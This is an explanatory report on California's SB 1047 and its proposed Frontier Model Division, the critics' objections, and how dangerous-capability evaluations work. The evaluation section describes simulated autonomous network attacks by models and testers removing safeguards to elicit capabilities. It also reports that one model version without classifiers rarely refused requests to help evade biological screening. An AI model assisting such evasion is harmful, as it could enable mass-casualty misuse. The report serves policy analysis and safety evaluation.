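# Can a Frontier Model Division or a similar regulator make AI safety standards workable?

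## What was the Frontier Model Division, and what would make a safety standard workable?

The Frontier Model Division was a proposed California agency to oversee safety tests of the most capable artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco included it in Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 but removed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the rest of the bill on 29 September 2024. Under the original plan, companies training the largest models would have tested them for the ability to cause disasters and reported to the Division. The Division would have issued guidance on good testing and advised the state's Attorney General when a company seemed to be breaking the law.

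The proposal is no longer active, but the problem it was meant to solve remains. A law can require developers to keep their models from causing catastrophes, but the requirement means little until someone decides which tests count and which results are unacceptable. It is still unclear whether a public agency can make those decisions in a form that developers can follow and courts can apply.

### Basic terms

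A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. To train one, developers use computers to perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so legislators usually decide which models a law covers by the computing power ("compute") used in training. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data, takes far less compute but can still change the model's behavior a good deal.

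In these laws, catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large damage. SB 1047 called it "critical harm" and listed four kinds. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. The second was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The third was the same level of harm caused by a model acting largely on its own, if the act would be a serious crime had a person done it. The fourth was any other harm of comparable severity.

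A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would enable this kind of harm, such as carrying out a network attack. Testers often look for uplift, meaning how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. They also have to consider elicitation, the work of bringing out the most the model can do through prompts, tools and further training, because a dangerous model can look harmless if they put in too little effort. Early drafts of SB 1047 contained both ideas without naming them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, summarizes the March draft's definition of a "hazardous capability". The definition included uplift by requiring that the model enable a harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it.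 It accounted for elicitation by counting a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

Someone then has to decide what to do about a test result. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do at each one, in a safety framework, and they report the results for a particular model in a system card. A safety case is more ambitious because it gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. SB 1047 would have legally required each developer to write and follow a kind of safety framework called a "safety and security protocol".

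### The Division in the bill

The original text of Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) placed the Division inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's information technology projects. The Division's duties included monitoring the market for AI models and running confidential forums where developers could compare risk practices without breaking antitrust law. By June, the bill no longer included either duty.

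The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, and an Assembly committee then reworked the Division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the analysis for a hearing on 18 June, explains why. The committee wanted to require outside audits from 2028, by auditors the Division had accredited, and to have the Division adjust the compute thresholds that decided which models the law covered. With those two powers, the Division would determine who had to obey the law and how strictly, and the committee thought it needed supervision. The committee therefore moved the Division up to the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the Department of Technology, and put it under a new Board of Frontier Models.

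The Board had five seats. The Governor would fill three, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the AI industry, one from academia and one from the open-source community (developers who release models for anyone to download and modify). The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would fill one each. The committee hoped this mix would keep the Division's work fair, but it wrote no conflict-of-interest rule for the members. That is a strange omission, since one seat belongs to the industry the Division would supervise.

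In the June version the Division had to:

- review developers' yearly certifications of compliance and publish a summary of its findings;
- advise the Attorney General on possible violations;
- accredit outside auditors, for three years at a time;
- publish developers' safety incident reports in anonymized form;
- issue guidance, standards and best practices, including more specific requirements under the developers' general duties, and say which AI events would probably amount to a state of emergency;
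- appoint two advisory committees, one on emergencies and one on open-source AI;
- charge fees, no higher than the reasonable cost of its work;
- draft model jury instructions for lawsuits under the act and send them to the Judicial Council, which could adopt them or not;
- update the definition of a "covered model" by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The Division's listed powers did not include approving or forbidding a model, and the committee stressed that the bill created no licensing regime. A developer assessed its own model, judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and released it. The Division would already have had a copy of the developer's protocol, but the developer had until 30 days after release to submit the certification for the model itself. A chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification under penalty of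 perjury. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it. The Attorney General was responsible for any court action.

Even the Division's guidance had lost some of its force by then. In February, if developers could not certify a model as safe, the bill required them to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's. By June they only had to "consider" it. The Division's fees also went into a fund that it could spend only after the Legislature appropriated the money. In the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers still had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but the Division would no longer accredit auditors. It would instead publish advice on how to conduct an audit.

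### Which models the bill covered

All of this applied only to covered models. Until 2027, a model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. The developer calculated the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also counted. From 2027 the Division would set the compute thresholds, and the old ones would stay in force if it didn't issue any.

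To fall under the law, a new model had to exceed both 10^26 operations of compute and $100 million in cost. These thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Once compute became cheaper than that, a model using just over 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law, despite being as capable as before. The Assembly committee foresaw this and looked to future legislation as the remedy, because the Division could change the compute thresholds but could only publish a yearly inflation adjustment to the $100 million.

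The February draft had no dollar figure. It covered models above 10^26 operations and models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. That wording would have covered a cheap but very capable model, but developers would have had to guess whether they had built one. The later version was narrower, but it used a dollar figure that a company can calculate before it starts training.

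Compute is only a proxy for danger, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described ways it could fail. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would have covered no model then known to exist. (The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25.) Better data and design might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Alternatively, models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the Division needlessly.

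The fine-tuning figure troubled the committee more. Leaked specifications, which it warned might not be reliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. OpenAI's own documentation indicated that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. Yet the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until somebody else had used nearly a third of the original threshold's computing power to fine-tune it, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. It left the Division to correct the fine-tuning figure from 2027, through regulations that had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards.

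### Removal and veto

Wiener announced on 15 August 2024 that the Division would be cut from the bill. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributed this to feedback from stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and so had an interest in presenting the concession favourably. He wrote that the Government Operations Agency would take over the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

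The final text supports him on those three. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gave the agency each of them and required the Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The Board grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The bill also added the missing conflict-of-interest rule, which barred members from having a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated. The industry seat remained, so its holder would presumably have had to come from a firm too small for the law to cover.

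Other duties, such as publishing anonymized incident reports and drafting jury instructions, were no longer assigned to anyone. Developers would now send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, but the bill set up no technical staff in that office to read them. Auditors would come under tighter control than before, because the agency's rules for them would be binding, while the Division's advice had not been. Yearly audits would start in January 2026, but the rules for conducting them were not due until January 2027.

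The amended text appeared on 19 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and was revised again three days later. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The bill no longer included the Division at either vote, although some reference sources indicate that it did. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Creation of Frontier Model Division under Department of Technology*, a policy tracker entry, lists the Division as adopted on 28 August. It also places the Division in the Department of Technology, although the bill had moved it out of that department in June.

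Newsom then faced a month of lobbying. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which it would also have regulated, gave it measured support. According to Kohler (2024) in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, the two sides disagreed about whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risks at all, whether the federal government was likely to act in time, and whether a law against misuse would be a better approach. Newsom acknowledged the risks in his veto, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the following year.

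He then convened a working group to design a framework for regulating frontier models, which suggests that he accepted the need for a framework but objected to this bill's approach. The group published its final report in June 2025. A successor bill, SB 53, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Division had been dropped from the earlier bill because of complaints about overhead six weeks before Newsom's decision, so no governor ever had to approve or reject it.

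### Five conditions for a workable standard

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 argued about whether it was workable, but the bill did not define the word. The five conditions for workability below are this report's own and do not come from any statute, though most correspond to something the Division was supposed to do.

1. *A developer can tell in advance what is required.* A company about to spend more than $100 million on a training run needs to know the rules before it starts. SB 1047 went some way towards this by requiring each protocol to state its demands objectively, in enough detail for a third party to see readily whether the developer had followed it. But the developer wrote the protocol. Whether the protocol itself was good enough depended on a broader phrase in the statute, "reasonable assurance" until August and "reasonable care" afterwards. Reasonable care is the ordinary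 standard of negligence law, the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts have long experience of applying it to drivers and doctors and almost none of applying it to the training of AI models, and the Division's guidance was supposed to fill that gap.

2. *A test exists that bears on it.* A rule against unreasonable risk of mass casualties is only as good as the available measurements. Nobody can run the real event, so testers use stand-ins, such as an attack on a simulated network, and reason from the result to the danger. If the reasoning is weak, a developer can pass every test, sign its certification honestly and still release something dangerous. No amount of legal drafting repairs this.

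3. *An outsider can check the result.* The July text required protocols detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The enrolled bill kept a version of this, as a duty to record the tests and their results in the same detail before release. It also let developers black out parts of the protocols and audit reports that they published, to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, with the full text available to the Attorney General on request. Auditors would see unredacted materials "as necessary". The bill did not mention giving them the model itself, and an auditor who can read a test report but cannot rerun the test is taking a good deal on trust.

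4. *The agency can keep the standard current.* The Division had to revise the covered-model definition every year and review its other guidance every 24 months. This condition pulls against the first one. Each revision makes the standard fit the technology better and makes it harder for a company to plan around, so the agency has to know when a change is worth the disruption. It also needs people who understand the newest models, and the money to pay them.

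5. *A court can apply it.* Somebody outside the field will eventually have to decide whether a developer did enough. That was the point of the jury instructions. Once the Division was gone, the drafters put a list of considerations straight into the statute for judging reasonable care, among them the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. The comparison is the most usable item, because a judge or jury can lay two documents side by side. It is also the riskiest. If the whole industry tests badly, a developer that tests as badly as everyone else will look careful, and the bill's only protection against that was to call the considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

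## Why did critics call the 2024 bill's safety standard unworkable?

SB 1047's safety standard kept changing during the debate. LegiScan lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024, and several well-known objections concern wording that the drafters had already deleted or were about to delete. Other objections still applied after all the amendments, and these matter more because anyone who regulates frontier models will face them too.

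### From "exclude the possibility" to "reasonable care"

The February text was the strictest. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A developer that made the determination had to certify its grounds to the Division under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from nearly all of the bill's other duties.

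The determination was difficult to make because the model did not exist yet. The California Legislature's February text let a developer make it if the new model would score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than a model outside the law that plainly had no hazardous capability, or than another model that had already qualified. That might work for a large but mediocre model, but it was little use to a company trying to build the best model in the world.

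The drafters later renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and replaced "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance", which they defined only as something less than full or practical certainty. A developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied with the other duties. This protection did not apply if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. The bill counted a problem as foreseeable if a developer of a comparable model, or a recognized testing or standards body, had identified it before the release. In June, the drafters removed the exemption and, with it, this unusually clear guidance on what a company had to know.

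From June, the bill required every developer of a covered model to have a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to identify specific tests sufficient to provide this assurance. In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The change was substantive because it shifted the standard from a claim about the model to the developer's conduct.

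The table shows what a hypothetical company would have needed under the early drafts and under the final bill. The company plans to spend $200 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it cannot rule out a hazardous capability. The early column combines the February text with the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, and the final column uses the California Legislature's enrolled text.

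| | Early drafts (February and March) | Final text (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Cybersecurity protections; a way to shut the model down fully; a protocol naming the tests and results that would reasonably exclude a hazardous capability; implementation of all guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and of industry best practice; a copy of the protocol with the Division | Reasonable cybersecurity protections; a way to shut the model down fully; a protocol describing a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown; a redacted copy of the protocol, published and sent to the Attorney General |
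| Before release | Results of capability tests run under the protocol; if these did not clear the model, safeguards against misuse of the model and of modified copies, and requirements for people who build on it | An assessment of whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm; a record of the specific tests and results, detailed enough for others to replicate; safeguards chosen with reasonable care |
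| Each year | A review of the protocol; a certification of compliance to the Division, signed by a senior officer | A review of the protocol and safeguards; an independent audit from 2026, with a redacted report published; a signed statement of compliance to the Attorney General, including the risk that the protocol is not enough |

The final list is no shorter than the early one, but a developer no longer had to name its tests months before it had anything to test. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, had asked for this change in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It wrote that a training run can last several months, so a developer cannot practically describe every later test in reproducible detail before the run starts. Calvin gave much the same reason for the amendment.

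The company also faced less risk of a fine. Until August, the bill would have let the state seek large penalties for a violation that hurt nobody. The final text limited the main penalty to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose careless testing led to none of these would not owe it. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for this company.

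The Attorney General could still ask a court to order such a developer to comply. The final text was broader on this point than the June draft, which had confined injunctions to cases of harm or imminent risk. Calvin replied that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That does limit injunctions, but a judge would still have to decide whether a poor test alone threatens such injury.

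### Proving that a capability is absent

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the limited duty exemption a "perpetual catch-22". In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the Chamber argued that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it without first showing that it was safe. The second claim was wrong, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it first adopted a protocol and the other safeguards. But the Chamber had found a real fault. The early text also barred developers from starting training while an unreasonable risk remained, so they would have had to judge the risk of a model that did not yet exist.

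The committee abolished the exemption because it considered the developers' position confusing. It also reasoned that if the bill presumed models above a certain size were risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. Abolishing the exemption removed the paradox, but it also meant that developers of large, harmless models could no longer avoid the bill's duties.

A more basic objection, which doesn't depend on timing, is that although a test can reveal a capability, a clean result shows only that these testers, using these methods, did not find it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, raised a related problem in a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that no standardized evaluations yet existed that would let a developer confirm a system was able to cause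 critical harm. If she was right, the tests could not reliably establish either that a system had a dangerous capability or that it lacked one.

The bill's defenders fairly replied that it never demanded proof. "Reasonable assurance" expressly excluded certainty, and "reasonable care" shifted the question to the quality of the developer's work. That answers the claim that the bill required the impossible, but it doesn't tell a company when it has done enough. The final text also kept a ban on releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without mentioning care or giving a figure for how much risk is unreasonable. On its face, the ban could apply even to a developer that had tested its model as well as anyone in the world could. Any regulator that relies on such tests will have to choose how much doubt to tolerate, and SB 1047 left that choice to the developer, subject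 to later review by a court.

The oath made this uncertainty more worrying. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, objected in a 2 August letter to Wiener that officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms their models might reasonably cause. These are judgments, and an officer might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. The firm predicted that lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications useless.

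Wiener had argued that perjury requires purposeful conduct. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that this was generally correct but said California's test was willfulness combined with knowledge of the facts. An honest misjudgment was therefore unlikely to send anyone to prison. The drafters removed the perjury clause in August anyway, leaving the ordinary law on false documents submitted to a public agency. This fully met the objection to perjury, but the officer still had to sign a statement about much the same risks, and lawyers would presumably have given much the same advice.

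### Models that other people modify

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model. Lofgren expected that companies would stop releasing open-source models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. She cited a July 2024 federal report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

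Anthropic opposed the bill as it then stood, but it gave the best answer to the Chamber. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody blames the manufacturer, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help with destructive acts, so Anthropic thought the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. I expect that argument to be strongest where the developer runs the model on its own computers, because someone who has downloaded a model can train the refusals away, and the developer may never find out.

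The amendments narrowed the problem by making a developer responsible only for harm that its model caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a criminal who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The developer would not be responsible in that case, because access to its model made no difference. The June amendments had already excluded modified copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement, and the August text made clear that the covered model itself was also excluded once outside that control. These changes answered Lofgren's and Andreessen Horowitz's fear that every downloaded model would need a remote kill switch.

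Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. This seems to be a misreading. The duties applied to a "developer", which since June had meant someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power (3 × 10^25 operations). The firm was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and the August text added one of $10 million. But the bill's main thresholds implied a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, so that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million. The new minimum would therefore have made no difference until computing power cost a third as much.

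The bill's final definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap modifications that had most worried the Assembly committee, probably because of a drafting slip. The developer's testing procedure still had to address modifications of every kind, but it remained unclear how much tampering by strangers a careful developer must anticipate. A regulator could answer that by specifying which modifications testers should try, which the final bill did not do.

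### Size as a stand-in for danger

The Assembly committee had already admitted that computing power was an imperfect guide to risk. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the thresholds would soon cover startups. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone.

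The growth rate is a serious point. If the most advanced models of mid-2024 used about 10^25 operations, as the committee believed, models would pass 10^26 in about 20 months at that pace. Some of the firm's other evidence was weaker. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but developers had trained them from scratch, and the 3 × 10^25 figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. It also pointed to startups that had raised well over $100 million, but the bill counted the cost of the computing power for a single model, and a company can raise that much without spending it on one training run.

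The firm also feared that the Division would have unlimited discretion to move the thresholds. The Assembly committee called that discretion "considerably constrained", and the Division could not lower the $100 million floor, which was the protection that mattered to small companies. The amendments kept the floor and did not address models that are cheap to train but still dangerous. Any regulator that has to decide whom to cover before training starts will face a version of this problem, because it has no test results to go on.

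### Guidance that hardens into law

Lofgren wrote in August that firms would have to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist, although since June the bill had only required them to consider it. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that courts and regulators often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, even when nobody has to follow them. It cited a California case in which the court described a labor agency's opinion letters as useful but non-binding. A developer that tested its model in an unorthodox way could therefore be taken to court for departing from guidance it had no duty to follow.

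The August amendments did not remove this possibility and in one respect made it more likely, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will naturally look at what the experts recommended. Anthropic (2024), writing to Newsom on 21 August, described another way this could happen. Auditors working under the Government Operations Agency's rules would have to judge compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. Developers would have to undergo the audit, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Anthropic's best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but it worried that the wording was ambiguous.

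I don't think this objection fits well with another complaint in the same Andreessen Horowitz letter, that "reasonable assurance" was hopelessly vague. Guidance makes a vague duty clearer only if people can rely on it, which gives it some legal force. A regulator can reduce the danger by consulting before it publishes and by saying that other methods are acceptable, but it can't offer developers certainty while promising that its advice will never count against them.

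### Setting standards before the science exists

In its July letter, Anthropic argued against the Division itself. It said the agency would have a broad and vague mandate to define standards in a field without established best practices, would have no experience building frontier models, and might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. Anthropic cited its own experience as evidence. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still uncovered many ambiguities.

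That is good evidence against fixing detailed rules in 2024, but weaker evidence against having a standard at all, because Anthropic found the ambiguities by applying one. The company also reported that the policy was effective and its burden reasonable, and said private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any catastrophe, the state would act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, if it lied about the protocol, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the harm. Anthropic thought this would appeal even to companies that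 doubted the danger, because they could decline to guard against it "at their own peril".

The public would also be at risk. People killed in an attack gain nothing from a later judgment against the developer, and a company facing claims on that scale might not be able to pay them. The Assembly committee had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulators who wait for concrete harm will almost certainly be too late. Deterrence also needs a standard, because a court can't find that a protocol fell short of best practices until somebody has said what those practices were. Without a public body, the companies themselves would probably define them.

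Wiener said that his amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic thought the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The amendments removed the Division, the perjury clause and an unrelated rule on uniform pricing. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud companies identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic had also wanted the state to be allowed to raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and the final text allowed both. Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

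Other critics kept their objections. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had become more flexible and clearer, but still found "substantial problems" with its underlying design. Three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Redrafting could not easily answer the objection that the requirements were premature, because it was about timing.

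Anthropic later described the bill more harshly. When it endorsed SB 53, the successor bill, it contrasted the new disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier effort. That phrase fairly describes the February draft, which would have required developers to implement all official guidance. It fits the final text poorly, since that text named no particular test and set no pass mark. In August 2024, Anthropic had told Newsom that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, or August 2026 at the earliest.

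## How do tests for dangerous capabilities work?

Testers now have many tests for dangerous capabilities, but still no agreed set of the standardized evaluations that Zoe Lofgren found missing in 2024. Developers publish results with each major model, and government institutes and non-profit groups run their own tests. How much a regulator can conclude from a result depends on how the testers got it.

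### From a threat to a decision

Testers start with a threat scenario, a description of who might cause the harm and how. One of SB 1047's critical harms was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Suppose a small criminal gang has a stolen password for a water company's network but no skilled hackers, so it tells an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack. The test has to measure whether the model can do what the gang needs, which is to explore the network, find weaknesses and move from machine to machine for hours with little human help.

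The stand-in for the water company could be a simulated computer network with planted weaknesses. Testers assume that a model able to take over this network could also take over a network like the company's real one, but this assumption is often hard to check.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. They also limit how many tokens it can use on each attempt. They may ask the developer for a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. These choices can change the result a good deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, limits one set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. AISI acknowledges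 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what the newest models can do.

Scoring is simple if the task has a definite end, such as retrieving a hidden file. It is harder if the model's output is written advice, because an expert has to judge whether the advice would have worked.

The developer compares the results with its capability thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at Critical for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this rating means Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against several well-defended systems, without a person guiding it from one stage to the next.

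No test score converts directly into that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* cited internal tests from the previous few days "in addition to expert assessments", and concluded only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Developers had already made similar judgments about biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. SB 1047 never settled how much doubt to tolerate, but in these cases the developers acted as if the capability were present until they could show that it was not.

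In the last step, the developer decides how to secure and release the model. OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology. OpenAI also planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first. Anthropic released one model as two products. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

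### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. Testers ask the model about topics such as virology or why a laboratory procedure went wrong, then mark the answers. They can run the same questions on every new model within hours and compare the scores. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that anyone could put that knowledge to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of these questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

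The answers may also have been in a model's training data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to prevent this in Bio-Probe. The company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

Agent tasks go further by requiring the model to act. Testers give it a goal and a simulated environment, often a computer with ordinary software tools. A program can usually check whether it succeeded. Success is strong evidence that the model can do that task under those conditions, but failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Realistic environments also take a lot of work to build, and they are still simpler than the real world.

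In expert probing, specialists question the model, follow up on odd answers and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. AISI began testing in 2023 by having experts probe models through chat. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to write a test for, but the results depend heavily on who the experts are and how long they have.

Specialists often combine probing with fixed tests. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio compared versions of the model with different layers of protection. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that without one outer layer, the classifiers that screen for dangerous biology, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Earlier models had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. After getting access, SecureBio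 had four days to deliver its preliminary findings and 18 days to deliver its final report.

Controlled trials with people are the only tests that measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups with and without the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Trials are slow and expensive, and for safety the volunteers make something harmless. By the time the results appear, developers have usually released better models.

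### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known agent task is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model begins with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. AISI counts the steps the model completes as it uses up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

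Counting completed steps gives more information than a pass or a fail. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for much of that lead, because the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6.

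In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed in April because it got stuck in the office part of the simulated network, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

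Both checkpoints had the same product name, so a rule requiring a developer to test "the model" would have to specify which version to test and when a new version needs another test.

AISI cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical level is about well-protected systems, so even finishing The Last Ones every time would not show whether a model belonged at that level.

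### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work that could be put to harmful use. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

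The participants had five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a kind used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

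The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

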